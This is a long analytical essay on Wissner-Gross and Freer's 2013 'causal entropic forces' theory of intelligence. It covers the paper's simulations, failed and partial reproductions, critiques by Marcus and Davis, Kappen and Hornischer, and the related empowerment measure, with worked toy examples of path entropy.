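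Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent that estimated the causal entropic force from its own model of the world might survive better, because it would be better prepared for change. They compare such agents to organisms competing for resources, except that the agents compete "to consume future histories". On this reading, the force is a decision rule that brains or computers might follow, and thermodynamics supplies its mathematical form but not its cause.

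### What the user has to supply

Wissner-Gross and Freer write that "only two free parameters", T_c and τ, completely determine the force. That is true once someone has described the system, but the force also depends heavily on that description.

The largest item is a model of the world. Calculating a path's probability requires knowing the laws of motion, where the walls are, how the surroundings disturb the system and what happens in a collision. The programmer of a simulation already knows all this, but an animal would have to learn it, and the theory doesn't explain how. Solomonoff's theory does explain how to learn a model from data, but not what to do with it. The force also depends on the model being right. If a walker looks two steps ahead and wrongly believes that there is a wall between cells 3 and 4, it calculates a path entropy of 1 bit for each of cells 1, 2 and 3, so nothing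 pushes it toward the real middle.

Someone also has to choose the horizon τ, because Wissner-Gross and Freer's condition sets a lower limit but no upper limit or best value. Balancing a pole needs a horizon of a few seconds, while a squirrel storing nuts needs one of several months. The theory doesn't include a rule for combining these horizons in an agent that has both kinds of task. Hutter also had to choose a horizon for AIXI.

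The temperature T_c matters whenever the force competes with something else. At a low T_c, gravity keeps the pole hanging, while at a high T_c the force dominates, even if following it uses a great deal of energy. The theory uses T_c as a measure of an agent's strength but includes no account of how an agent should weigh open futures against hunger or fatigue.

Finally, the modeler has to choose which parts of the system the force acts on and which parts count toward the entropy, and these can differ. In the cart-and-pole simulation, the force acts only on the cart, but the path entropy also includes the pole's motion, which is why the force drives the cart to move the pole.

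Changing what counts as part of the system can change the walker's behaviour completely. Suppose a switch in cell 5 starts a machine elsewhere that tosses a coin at every step from then on. If the coin counts as part of the system, the two-step path entropies for cells 1 to 5 become 1, 1.5, 2, 2 and 3 bits. The force now pushes the walker past the middle to cell 5, where it turns the machine on. Once the machine is running, the coin adds 2 bits to every cell's path entropy, so the force points back to the middle. If the coin belongs to the surroundings, the switch doesn't affect the force, and the walker goes straight to cell 3.

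The coin is of no use to the first walker, which would be equally drawn to anything that behaved unpredictably, though an observer might describe the walker as curious or as using a tool. Machine-learning researchers use a quantity with a similar name that avoids this problem. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the entropy of a path into randomness in how the world responds and randomness in the agent's choices. It calls only the second part "causal entropy" and excludes the first as an unwanted influence. Wissner-Gross and Freer cite early work on this approach, but their own measure includes both parts, so a choice the walker makes and a coin toss it can't control add equally to the openness of its future.

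## 2013: Four simulations and the dispute over what they show

The walker on the five cells tends to move toward a switch that starts a useless coin-tossing machine, because the tosses add to the variety of possible paths. Something similar happens in two of the four simulations that Wissner-Gross and Freer reported in 2013, where a disc representing an animal frees another disc and then knocks it around. The other two, a particle in a box and a cart with a pole, are simpler.

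Wissner-Gross and Freer chose tool use and cooperation because both are central to the theory of the "cognitive niche". According to this theory, humans evolved an unusual combination of mental abilities that lets them adapt to competition faster than they could through natural selection.

### A particle and a pole

The particle moves in a two-dimensional box, where the force can push it in any direction, and it drifts to the centre. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that the centre is farthest from the walls, so a particle jostled at random can take the widest variety of paths from there, though Kappen denies that their equation yields any force in this case. Wissner-Gross and Freer contrast the result with ordinary diffusion. If a diffusing particle starts near the left wall, its average position moves slowly toward the middle, but its most likely position stays where it started.

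A spring attached to the middle of the box would also hold the particle there. If someone moved a wall, the spring would keep pulling the particle to the old centre, whereas a force recalculated from the possible paths should take it to the new one. That flexibility might reasonably be called "adaptive", but a particle settling in a box of fixed size doesn't demonstrate it.

In the second simulation, the force on the cart swings up the hanging pole and balances it. Wissner-Gross and Freer explained that an upright pole can easily reach any other angle. A whirling pole also passes through every angle, but they argued that a pole whirling clockwise keeps its clockwise momentum, so its possible paths vary less in that respect. Earlier researchers had shown that random jolts can help to stabilise an upright pole. In this simulation, the mere possibility of future jolts also lifts the pole from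 its hanging position.

The cart and pole is a standard model of walking on two legs, and Wissner-Gross and Freer noticed that their pole wobbled much as people sway when they stand. A later experiment with people makes this comparison harder to interpret. In *Skilled motor control of an inverted pendulum implies low entropy of states* (2023), Catenacci Volpi, Greaves and colleagues asked participants to balance poles of different lengths. Participants who balanced well kept the pole in a focused, well-controlled set of states, which gave them a low entropy of states, but they had a high entropy of actions.

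This is consistent with the simulation, because a pole can stay within a few degrees of vertical while many paths remain open to it. But someone who only wants the pole to stay up would also keep it that close to vertical, so a similar wobble is weak evidence that people balance in order to keep their futures open.

### Two puzzles from animal experiments

Wissner-Gross and Freer based the third simulation on experiments in which chimpanzees and crows use objects to reach into confined spaces. The force acts on a large disc, which represents the animal. One small disc, the potential tool, lies in the open, and another sits in a tube too narrow for the large disc. The large disc hits the tool disc, which enters the tube and knocks the other disc loose. The large disc can then bump the freed disc around, which Wissner-Gross and Freer call a sort of "play".

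Their equation favours this outcome because it counts the third disc's possible paths too. The disc adds nothing to the variety of paths while it sits in the tube, but once it is free, every direction in which it might bounce adds to that variety. A real crow, however, gets food out of a tube to eat it. If the large disc swallowed the freed disc, the extra variety would disappear, so the equation as applied here gives the animal no reason to eat the food.

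The fourth simulation copies a test in which two chimpanzees, rooks or elephants must pull both ends of a rope at the same time to bring an object within reach. Two discs sit in separate compartments, and a causal entropic force acts on each independently. The compartments also contain two light "handle" discs joined by a string. The string winds around a horizontal bar that can move up and down, and a target disc rests on the bar, out of reach.

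Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that pulling on both ends of the string at once brings the target down with much more force than pulling on one end, or on both at different times. They also started the two discs in uneven positions, so that one would lose the string if they didn't coordinate when they began to push. In the simulation, the discs lined up, pushed down on the handles together and brought the target into their compartments, where they could knock it about.

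Choosing the masses this way is reasonable, because a test of cooperation has to be one that an animal can't pass alone, and the uneven start makes the task harder. But one successful set of values doesn't show how often the discs would cooperate with different ones. The equation also counts the paths of the whole system, so the same outcomes are good for both discs and they have nothing to compete for. The simulation is therefore evidence of coordination between partners whose interests already agree, whereas two hungry animals may each want all the food.

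Wissner-Gross and Freer believed no simple physical process had passed standard animal cognition tests like these before. But the simulation's model of the world already includes the fact that a stick fits into a tube, which a crow has to discover.

### Attempts to reproduce the particle in a box

The main paper contains no numerical values for the masses, temperatures or time horizons in the four simulations. Wissner-Gross and Freer put the details of the systems, the calculations and their control experiments in a supplement, and promised to release their software.

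In 2017 a programmer started trying to reproduce Wissner-Gross and Freer's box experiment from the paper and its supplement. The program generates random walks from the particle's current position, estimates how likely a walk is to end at each point, and uses the estimate to choose the next move. The programmer warns in the notes that the code "cannot reproduce the experiment reliably". In one diagram the particle's next move points the wrong way, which the programmer attributes to an error in the code.

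*Notes On Entropic Forcing* describes a Python version in which the particle does reach the centre and stay near it. The program tries several pushes, follows each with random moves, and estimates how crowded the end points are. It then adds up the pushes, giving each a negative weight that grows with the crowding around its end point. Suppose a particle near the left wall tries three pushes to the left, whose end points are bunched together with a density of 0.4, and three to the right, whose end points are spread out with a density of 0.1. Because the weights are negative, the leftward pushes contribute 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the right and the rightward pushes contribute 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the left, so the particle moves right.

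The minus sign may explain why the first program failed, since that program moves toward the most likely end points instead of away from them. Even the successful version doesn't clearly confirm the paper, because it measures the variety of destinations instead of routes, and on the five cells those two measures could push the walker in opposite directions.

Sampling would be a bigger problem in the tool puzzle. The first program's example settings use 200 random walks, which may be plenty for an empty box. But if only one random future in 10,000 knocked the disc out of the tube, a sample of 200 would have about a 2 per cent chance of including a success. Without one, the program couldn't detect any benefit in hitting the tool.

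Other programmers have borrowed the idea without trying to repeat the simulations. In *AutonomousAgents*, Fishberg, Wong and Huver used it to steer through mazes and play checkers. At a junction, their program simulates random moves after a left turn and after a right turn, then takes the turn that leads to more "acceptable" outcomes. This is practical, but the programmer has to decide what is acceptable, and that decision brings back some of the goal that the original theory was supposed to do without.

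### What Wissner-Gross claimed in public

The paper is fairly cautious, though Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that their proposal could lead to a "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour. Wissner-Gross went further in interviews and talks. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), published the same day as the paper, quotes him as saying, "We basically view this as a grand unified theory of intelligence." He admitted that this sounded "perhaps impossibly ambitious".

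Wissner-Gross was more careful with Monroe (2013), in *Model Suggests Link between Intelligence and Entropy*, an article for the American Physical Society. Monroe describes the simulations as a thought experiment. The theory was not a literal model of how intelligence develops, and Wissner-Gross acknowledged that people don't agree on what intelligence is. But he also told Monroe that he had reproduced grammar-driven language, a result that isn't in the paper. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Wissner-Gross and Freer thank in the paper for helpful discussions, praised it as an "intriguing new insight into the physics of intelligence".

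Wissner-Gross had also founded a start-up, Entropica, which shared its name with the simulation software. Its promotional video showed the discs beside real animals and suggested that the tool-using disc had applications in manufacturing and agriculture. It also showed the software directing a fleet of ships and earning money by trading stocks, "without being told to do so". According to the narration, the stock was simulated and "range traded", meaning that its price moved up and down between limits. Buying low and selling high is almost guaranteed to make money in such a market, whereas real prices can fall and never recover.

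In November 2013, Wissner-Gross presented the work in a TEDx talk, *A new equation for intelligence*, which TED's editors later featured on their site. The equation was F = T∇S, with a τ added to mark the time horizon, and he compared it to E = mc². He also defined intelligence as a physical process that tries to maximise future freedom of action and avoid constraints. The paper had made the much weaker claim that a force produced behaviour resembling intelligence in four systems.

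He made a similar leap about goals when he told Inside Science that the software "self-determines what its own objective is" and, unlike almost any other AI, needs no explicit goal. Nobody programmed the cart to balance the pole, but the programmers did build in a quantity for every system to increase. The software only works out how to increase it in each situation. In *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, one commenter described this built-in objective as a utility function that amounts to "maximize entropy in the environment".

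### Marcus and Davis's critique

Within three weeks of the paper's publication, Marcus and Davis (2013) attacked it and its publicity in a *New Yorker* article, *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything*. Besides complaining that the physics was make-believe, they argued that its inspiration came from the wrong scale. They said that ideas about how galaxies form give no reason to expect causal entropic forces in a single animal, and that nobody had found such forces at work in neurons or muscles.

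They also doubted that any single principle could handle language, chess and stock trading, and compared the promise to "a television set that walks your dog". This general argument is much weaker now that researchers use large neural networks for a huge range of tasks. But those networks learn from data and feedback, not by maximising path entropy, so their success doesn't support Wissner-Gross's theory.

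Marcus and Davis's best objection is that the right behaviour emerges only if someone sets up the simulation in the right way. They wrote that in the tool puzzle, Wissner-Gross arranged the simulation so that the ape disc would have the most options when it could touch the food disc. The force then moved the ape disc toward that outcome. There is no general method for applying the theory to real-world data, and no way to make sure that a system's goals match its programmer's.

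A commenter in the LessWrong discussion similarly argued that you could run a simulation under any rule, see where the discs end up, and only then call them a hand, a tool and a piece of food, so that the result looks like something a clever animal would want. The commenter added that at least as much of a real animal's intelligence would lie in choosing what to maximise as in maximising it.

This is slightly unfair to Wissner-Gross and Freer, who modelled the puzzle on existing animal experiments and so had a reason to call the disc a tool before they ran the simulation. But the names don't affect the calculation. Suppose we call the disc in the tube a wasp. The masses, positions and possible paths are the same, so the large disc still lets it out, but the behaviour now looks stupid. We could add stings to the model and make them restrict the large disc's later movements, which might reverse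 the force. But we would then be building in the knowledge that wasps are bad for apes, which is much of what an ape needs to know to act intelligently here.

### Ball's defence and second thoughts

Marcus and Davis had used Ball's account of the work as an example of media hype. Ball replied in *Entropy strikes at the New Yorker* (2013) that they had misunderstood the paper. Wissner-Gross and Freer hadn't claimed that real particles gather in the middle of boxes. The simulations were interesting because they produced behaviour that nobody would have guessed from the rule alone. Marcus and Davis dismissed the simulations as "toy problems", but physicists often use deliberately oversimplified "toy models" to explore an idea.

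Ball thought a fairer complaint would be that inventing a law is pointless without good reason to think anything obeys it. He also rejected the demand that the method compete with the best AI, since the paper contained almost nothing about AI. His description of the paper is mostly right, apart from the brief suggestion about sampling imagined futures.

A week later, Ball had watched the Entropica video and decided he might have "spoken too hastily". He still defended the paper but found the video exaggerated. He thought that showing animals next to discs implied that the model explained the animals. He also saw little evidence for the commercial claims, and wondered whether the software had really made money or had just done reasonably well in a simple stock market simulation.

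By then Davis had suggested to him that part of the disagreement came from their different fields. A physicist may admire a short equation that produces something like elementary intelligence. Psychologists and AI researchers want theories that explain or compute more than existing ones do, and care little whether they are short. Ball thought this was right. It explains why each side could find the other unreasonable, but it doesn't justify the TED talk's definition of intelligence, because even an elegant definition has to give sensible results in ordinary cases.

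### Eating the grape

Marcus and Davis offered two examples of intelligent behavior that gives up options. Apes prefer grapes to cucumbers, and when they can have either, they take the grape instead of waiting forever to keep their options open. People who marry deliberately restrict their options, and this doesn't make them irrational or unintelligent.

Ball answered that Wissner-Gross and Freer had never claimed that the principle governs all intelligent behaviour. Bacteria swim toward higher concentrations of certain chemicals, and we can call that rudimentary cognition even though people sometimes walk away from smells they like. This answer defends the simulations, which show at most that the force is one way to get behaviour that looks intelligent, but it doesn't defend the TED talk's definition, which also covers apes and married people.

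To apply the definition to the grape, suppose that at each step an ape waits, takes the grape or takes the cucumber with equal probability, and that nothing can vary after it eats. The path entropy over one step is about 1.6 bits before the ape eats and zero afterward. The gap grows when the ape looks further ahead, so the force would keep it away from both foods until it starved.

According to Marcus and Davis, Wissner-Gross thought an ape eats because a well-fed ape can do more later. To add this to the example, suppose the energy from a grape allows ten further free choices between left and right, or 10 bits, while a cucumber allows only three. If the horizon is long enough to include all of them, the path entropy is 10 bits after the grape, 3 after the cucumber and about 8.9 while the ape is undecided. The force now pushes the ape towards the grape.

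So the theory can explain the grape, but only after we put the food's value into the model. It makes the testable prediction that animals should like food for the freedom it gives them later. Rats, however, will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which provides no energy. A defender could say that rats evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet things usually provide energy. That is plausible, but it explains the rat's behaviour by what helped its ancestors survive and reproduce, and the rat itself gains no future options by drinking.

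### Marriage and other commitments

In his talk, Wissner-Gross gave a general reply to cases in which people give up options. He compared pursuing a goal to going through a tunnel, which confines you for a while but lets you reach many more places afterwards. Similarly, an investor ties up money now to have more of it later.

Many commitments do work like this, so not every restriction is a counterexample. Someone who signs an enforceable promise to repay a loan gives up the freedom to keep the money, but without the promise no bank would lend it. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive, which left him free to do other things later.

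But this reply can justify almost any choice. Suppose a single person has four equally likely ways to spend each year, which add 2 bits of path entropy per year. Marriage leaves two ways in each of the first two years and eight in every later year, because the couple can pool their money and help each other. Over three years, staying single gives 6 bits and marrying gives 5, so the theory favours staying single. Over five years, staying single gives 10 bits and marrying gives 11, so it favours marriage. We could also reverse either result by changing the list of options, which is what Marcus and Davis meant when they said that the theory needs a different account of what counts as an option in each situation.

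The equation itself is still falsifiable. Once someone has fixed the system, its laws of motion, the horizon and the strength of the force, the equation predicts a particular movement, and a simulation can show that the prediction is wrong. In the explanation of marriage, nothing is fixed in advance, so we can choose a long horizon after seeing that someone married, or a short one if they stayed single.

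A fair test would estimate a person's horizon from one kind of decision, such as saving for retirement, and use it to predict another. If the prediction failed, a defender could still blame the horizon, because people may look further ahead in some parts of life than in others. But no choice of horizon explains some decisions, such as when a person with a week to live marries someone they love, since they won't live to gain any freedom from it. We could count the surviving spouse's freedom, but the theory would then depend on whose futures the person cares about, which is a matter of values that path entropy doesn't determine.

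### A thermostat

A thermostat raises the opposite problem, that a definition might count something as intelligent when it isn't. Suppose a room starts at 20 degrees and, without a thermostat, its temperature rises or falls by one degree at random each minute. Over ten minutes, the path entropy is 10 bits. If a thermostat uses every second minute to return the room to 20 degrees, the entropy falls to 5 bits. Because the thermostat reduces the variety of futures, it correctly fails to qualify as intelligent under the definition.

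But this verdict depends on counting only the air. If the system includes people who can work, cook or play in a comfortable room but have to leave a freezing one, the thermostat may increase the variety of futures. The choice of boundary matters for the human body too. Sweating and shivering reduce the variety of its temperatures but keep the person alive to do other things. Under a definition based only on the effect on possible futures, both the thermostat and shivering would count as intelligent if we drew the boundary widely enough.

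We could instead require a system to choose its actions by working out their effects on its possible futures. That would exclude the thermostat, which keeps heating the house to 20 degrees after everyone has left for the weekend. It would also exclude the particle, the cart and the discs, since the computer running the simulation works out those effects for them.

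## 2013: The objection that the force is zero in the authors' own examples

Marcus and Davis questioned what the simulations meant, but they accepted that the causal entropic force had produced the behaviour. Hilbert Kappen, of the neurophysics department at Radboud University, disputed this in a short comment from December 2013. He argued that under Wissner-Gross and Freer's own assumptions, the force on the particle in the box and on the cart is exactly zero. If he is right, something other than the force as published produced the motion in the simulations.

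### Adding up one-step entropies

In Wissner-Gross and Freer's model, the system's next state depends only on its present state and a fresh random push, not on how it got there. The entropy of a whole path is then the sum of the entropies of its steps:

S(x₀) = s(x₀) + Σ ⟨s(x_t)⟩

Here x₀ is the starting state and s(x) is the entropy of a single step taken from state x. The sum runs over the later steps, and the angle brackets denote an average over all the states the system might have reached by time t.

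The pushes follow a bell curve. For motion in one dimension, the entropy of a step is

s = ½ ln(2πν) + ½

where ν is the variance of the step. Nothing else about the system appears in this formula. Gravity or a spring can change where the next step is likely to land, but it only moves the centre of the bell curve and leaves the width alone. If the width is the same everywhere, every step adds the same amount of entropy, and a path of a given length has the same total wherever it begins. The force is the slope of that total, so it is zero.

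Wissner-Gross and Freer had listed three special cases in which their force vanishes, such as a system whose dynamics are the same at every position. Kappen's argument covers far more cases because it holds for any internal forces. Later work on the free energy principle, a theory of brain function, relies on the same mathematics. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), which also assumes constant noise, "the amplitude of random fluctuations determines the entropy of paths".

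The walker on five cells shows the effect if we change one rule. In an end cell, instead of always stepping inward, it now tosses a coin to decide whether to step inward or stay put. From cell 1, the two-step paths are 1–1–1, 1–1–2, 1–2–1 and 1–2–3, each with probability 1/4, which gives 2 bits. Every other cell also gives 2 bits, so the force disappears even though the walls still confine the walker, because its next step is no more predictable near a wall than elsewhere.

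The formula based on first pushes gives the same answer. In cell 1, two of the four paths begin with a push against the wall and two with a push inward. All four paths have equal weight, so the pushes cancel.

On this analysis, each new push adds the same amount of uncertainty whether the pole is up or down. The direction in which an upright pole falls adds no more, because it follows from earlier pushes whose effects the path already records. So the usual explanation of the cart and pole, that an upright pole has more possible futures than a hanging one because it can fall either way, also fails.

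### Shrinking the time step

Kappen also considered what happens if the random pushes come continuously instead of at fixed intervals. With the usual kind of continuous noise, halving the interval doubles the number of steps and halves the variance of each one, which lowers each step's entropy by half a bit. Ten steps of 2 bits each have a total entropy of 20 bits. Halving the interval repeatedly changes the total to 30, 40, 40, 0 and then −160 bits. The entropy of a continuous quantity is negative when its spread is small compared with the chosen unit. The total tends to minus infinity, so path entropy is not well defined in the continuous case.

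A common remedy is to use relative entropy, which compares the system's paths with those of a reference process that has the same noise but different forces. If u is the difference between the drift of the system and that of the reference process, the relative entropy in one dimension is

K(x₀) = ½ ⟨∫ u²/ν dt⟩

This quantity can depend on the starting state, and Kappen allows that its slope might give the reported force. But calculating it requires choosing a reference process, and Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one.

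The choice of reference process can reverse the force. Suppose a balloon drifts randomly over a field, with a variance of 1 square metre per second, and a wind of 2 metres per second blows north over the western half only. If the reference process has no wind, each second over the western half adds ½ × 2² = 2 to the relative entropy, and each second over the eastern half adds nothing. If the reference process has the same wind everywhere, each second over the eastern half adds 2, and each second over the western half adds nothing. Maximising entropy corresponds to minimising relative entropy, so the force points east with the first reference process and west with the second.

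Wissner-Gross and Freer could reply that they never needed the continuous limit, because their derivation uses a small but finite interval. But the earlier objection would still apply, since the force is zero for every finite interval.

### Walls that remove paths

Kappen recognised some exceptions to his argument. One is a wall that absorbs whatever hits it. Suppose a walker that steps off either end of the row vanishes, and we add up −p log₂ p over the surviving paths only. From cell 2, one of the four two-step paths is lost and the other three contribute half a bit each, for a total of 1.5 bits. The results for all five cells match those of the original rule:

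| Rule at the end cells | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always step inward | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Step inward or stay put | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Step inward or vanish | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Step inward or vanish, with surviving paths rescaled to a total probability of one | 1 | 1.58 | 2 | 1.58 | 1 |

Absorbing walls therefore do push the walker to the middle, and they are a reasonable model of death. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes a more recent theory in which agents that maximise path entropy avoid terminal states for this reason. But the push then comes entirely from the danger that the modeller has put at the walls.

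Kappen rejected this explanation because, he wrote, Wissner-Gross and Freer explicitly state that collisions with the walls are elastic in all their examples. The main paper never describes the collisions that way, so he presumably relied on the supplement. An elastic wall reflects a path without removing it. Each reflected path has the same probability as its mirror image, the path that would have gone straight through. Wissner-Gross and Freer's paths also include momentum, so a particle that has bounced can be distinguished from one that reached the same place directly. Elastic walls therefore act like the rule of stepping inward or staying put.

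The main paper states that paths that leave the allowed region have probability zero. With elastic walls this is true but has no effect, because no path leaves. If the simulations discarded paths that crossed the boundary, the statement describes absorbing walls, and the definition gives a nonzero force.

That reading conflicts with the derivation. Wissner-Gross and Freer dropped a term because the total probability of all paths doesn't change with the starting position, but with absorbing walls it does. The surviving two-step paths have a total probability of 1 from cell 3, 3/4 from cell 2 and 1/2 from cell 1. Rescaling brings each total back to 1, but the probability of a first step then depends on how many of the paths after it survive, so it no longer follows the simple bell curve in the derivation. Absorbing walls also explain the particle's behavior better than the pole's, because the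 pole has no wall to avoid as it swings.

### Uneven noise and hidden variables

Noise that varies from place to place would also produce a force. If the random steps were twice as wide in both directions in one corner of the two-dimensional box, each step taken there would have two more bits of entropy, one for each direction, and the force would draw the particle toward that corner. This can't happen under Wissner-Gross and Freer's equations, because the random pushes have the same variance everywhere.

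The cart and pole is less simple, because the same push doesn't always have the same effect. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) uses equations for this system in which a push accelerates the cart in proportion to 1/(M + m sin² θ), where M is the cart's mass, m is the pole's and θ is the pole's angle from hanging straight down. If the masses are equal, the same push accelerates the cart twice as much when the pole is vertical as when it is horizontal. The noise in the cart's velocity therefore varies with the pole's angle. But sin² θ is zero both when the pole is upright and when it hangs straight down, so this variation can't explain why the pole goes up. If anything, it would favour hanging, because a pole at the bottom tends to stay near vertical, while one at the top tends to fall through the horizontal.

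Kappen's other exception is a system with hidden variables. His sum of one-step entropies requires that the path include every variable that affects the next step. If it omits some, the others can be harder to predict from some starting states than from others. He thought this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle or the pole.

In the tool puzzle, the random pushes act only on the large disc. Once the small disc is out of the tube, it can bounce in many directions, but how the large disc hits it determines which one. A path that records both discs therefore gains no entropy when the small disc comes free. If the path recorded only the small disc, that disc's motion would be perfectly predictable inside the tube and unpredictable outside, so the force would act towards releasing it.

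But Wissner-Gross and Freer include every part of the system in their paths and, as Kappen points out, never mention that their results need hidden variables.

### What the simulations may have measured

None of this shows that the videos are wrong. A program can't add up every possible path, so it estimates path diversity from a sample, and the estimate may measure something other than path entropy. Hannes Hornischer (2015) shows how this can happen in his master's thesis at the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization, also called *Causal Entropic Forces*.

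Hornischer first put a particle on a grid and counted the routes that never hit a wall, which amounts to the last row of the table. For a particle one square away from touching two walls, 15 three-step routes begin with a step up and 15 with a step right, both away from the walls, while 9 begin with a step down and 9 with a step left. In a 10-by-10 box, a particle that always moved in the direction with the most routes reached the four central squares when the horizon was five steps.

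He then tried another measure of diversity, the area that the sampled routes cover. It gave similar results for short horizons, but when the number of steps approached the number of squares in the box, the particle moved toward the walls instead. Two reasonable measures of the "diversity of futures" can therefore move a particle in opposite directions.

For continuous motion, Hornischer repeated Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation and then replaced each path's probability with its spread, the average squared distance of the path's points from their mean position. Suppose a particle is one metre to the right of a wall, and a single push sends it left or right at one metre per second with equal probability. If it goes right, its distances from the wall over four seconds are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, with a spread of 2. If it goes left, it bounces, and the distances are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, with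 a spread of 1.04. The two paths are equally probable, so the original formula gives no force. The path to the right is more spread out, so Hornischer's version gives a force away from the wall.

The direction of the force again depends on the measure. The path to the left has more varied momentum because the bounce reverses the particle's momentum. The same method would therefore push the particle toward the wall if it were applied to momentum. Hornischer reversed the sign of the force for momentum so that walls would still repel the particle.

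Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, simulated crowds of up to 800 agents, which arranged themselves into chains and cell-like patterns. They define the agents' entropy by Wissner-Gross and Freer's formula but, according to the methods section, approximate it by the spread of positions. The patterns are therefore evidence about a force that depends on spread, not about causal path entropy itself.

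Something similar may have happened in 2013. The 2017 program for the box experiment, written from the supplement, measures only where its random walks end. If the original software did the same, it measured the variety of end points rather than of paths. The variety of end points depends on the starting state even when the noise is constant, because an elastic wall reflects walks that would have ended beyond it, and their end points then overlap with the others. A particle that starts at the wall has one bit less end-point entropy than one that starts far from any wall.

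This would also favour an upright pole, because being upright magnifies small disturbances. Half a second after the same slight sideways push, a one-metre pole with its weight at the end has moved about 2.3 times as far if it started upright as if it started hanging. The upright pole's destinations are therefore more spread out, by about 1.2 bits. This extra spread doesn't add to path entropy, because each moment of the fall is predictable from the moment before.

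Tiomkin and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They tested a "kicked" variant of the causal entropic force, which measures how strongly a single initial action affects the rest of the path and ignores variation that the agent can't control. They used this measure, calculated over the next half second, to control a simulated motor that was too weak to lift a pendulum directly. The motor swung the pendulum back and forth for about ten seconds until it reached the top, then held it there with very small pushes. They note that this variant maximises the system's sensitivity to the action, not the entropy of its paths.

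So the behaviour in the simulations may well be real, and a sensible rule, such as "go where small actions have large effects", may explain it. But that isn't the rule Wissner-Gross and Freer defined, and their thermodynamic argument doesn't support it.

### Canessa's comment

In 2013, Enrique Canessa, a physicist in Trieste, made a separate complaint in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*. He wrote that a model he had published in 2004 already contained the main relations in *Causal Entropic Forces*. His model treats a collection of moving, non-interacting particles as an elastic body and derives the tension in it from changes in entropy. He set four of his formulas beside four from the paper, and they match closely, except that one set uses sums where the other uses integrals.

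The resemblance is real but not very surprising, because anyone who defines a force as temperature times the slope of −Σ p ln p will get nearly the same second line. In Canessa's model, p is the probability that the system is in a certain state, while in Wissner-Gross and Freer's it is the probability of a future path. Canessa's formulas contain no time horizon, so he anticipated the algebra but not the idea of keeping futures open. He called the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true", but he didn't question whether the force exists.

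Wissner-Gross and Freer appear not to have published a reply to either comment. Anyone answering Kappen would have to state exactly what happens to a path at a wall, then calculate the path entropy at the edge and the centre of the box directly from the path probabilities.

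## 2014–2026: Later work on keeping options open

If Kappen is right, causal path entropy can't explain why the cart balances its pole, but an older measure of open options can. In 2005, eight years before *Causal Entropic Forces*, *Empowerment* by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv suggested that animals and robots might follow a general rule of preferring situations in which their actions make the most difference to what they later perceive.

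Klyubin and colleagues were looking for something that could guide an animal more quickly than evolution does. A single wrong action can kill, so an animal can't learn everything by trial and error, and many populations are too small for natural selection to test every behaviour. The researchers saw that some of the things animals and people seek give them more options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move around, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Players of the board game Othello improved when they learned to seek positions with many available moves.

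Counting moves isn't enough, though, because two moves can have the same result and one move can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore defined empowerment as

E = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits that the sensor reading reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions at random. Engineers call this maximum a channel capacity and use it to measure how much information a telephone line can carry. In empowerment, the channel runs from the agent's actions to its own sensors.

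### Control and noise

Suppose a room has two buttons and two lamps, and the agent presses one button at random. If each button always lights its own lamp, there are two equally likely paths, so the path entropy is 1 bit. The lamp also reveals which button the agent pressed, so empowerment is 1 bit too. The two measures separate when the wiring is faulty and a button sometimes lights the other lamp:

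| Chance that a button lights its own lamp | Path entropy | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 1.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Noise increases the variety of possible paths but reduces an agent's control. A causal entropic force would draw an agent toward the room with the useless buttons, while an agent that maximised empowerment would choose the room where the buttons work. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* describes a similar effect in simulations with several moving agents. Being near an agent whose behaviour is hard to predict lowers empowerment, so agents that maximise it avoid collisions.

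Kappen's objection doesn't apply to empowerment either. If the noise is the same everywhere, so is path entropy, but an agent's actions can still have more distinguishable results in some states than in others. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv showed this with a cart and pole in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008). Their program could push the cart left or right with 10 newtons of force. To score a state, it worked through all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes and calculated how much the pole's final angle would reveal about the sequence. It then made whichever push led to the higher-scoring state.

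The program kept the pole upright, although nobody had given it that goal. A pole that leans too far scores zero, because it falls whatever the cart does. A few leaning states scored slightly higher than the upright one, but the cart could not reach or stay in them. This test was easier than the 2013 test, because the pole stopped when it fell onto the cart and never had to swing up from below. Tiomkin and colleagues later used a related measure to build a controller that did swing a pendulum up.

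### Control over things that don't matter

Empowerment solves the problem of noise, but it also counts useless control. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged this in 2005 with the example of an animal that lives in complete darkness. If empowerment guided its evolution, the animal would lose its eyes unless it could produce a flash of light, in which case it would keep both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash served no purpose.

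A dial with a million settings that changes only its own display gives its user about 20 bits of empowerment, while a kitchen that can produce a thousand different meals gives about 10. A hungry agent that maximised empowerment over one action would therefore choose the dial. If it looked further ahead, it might choose the kitchen, because starving would also end its control over the dial. But an agent that would be equally well fed either way would still choose the dial.

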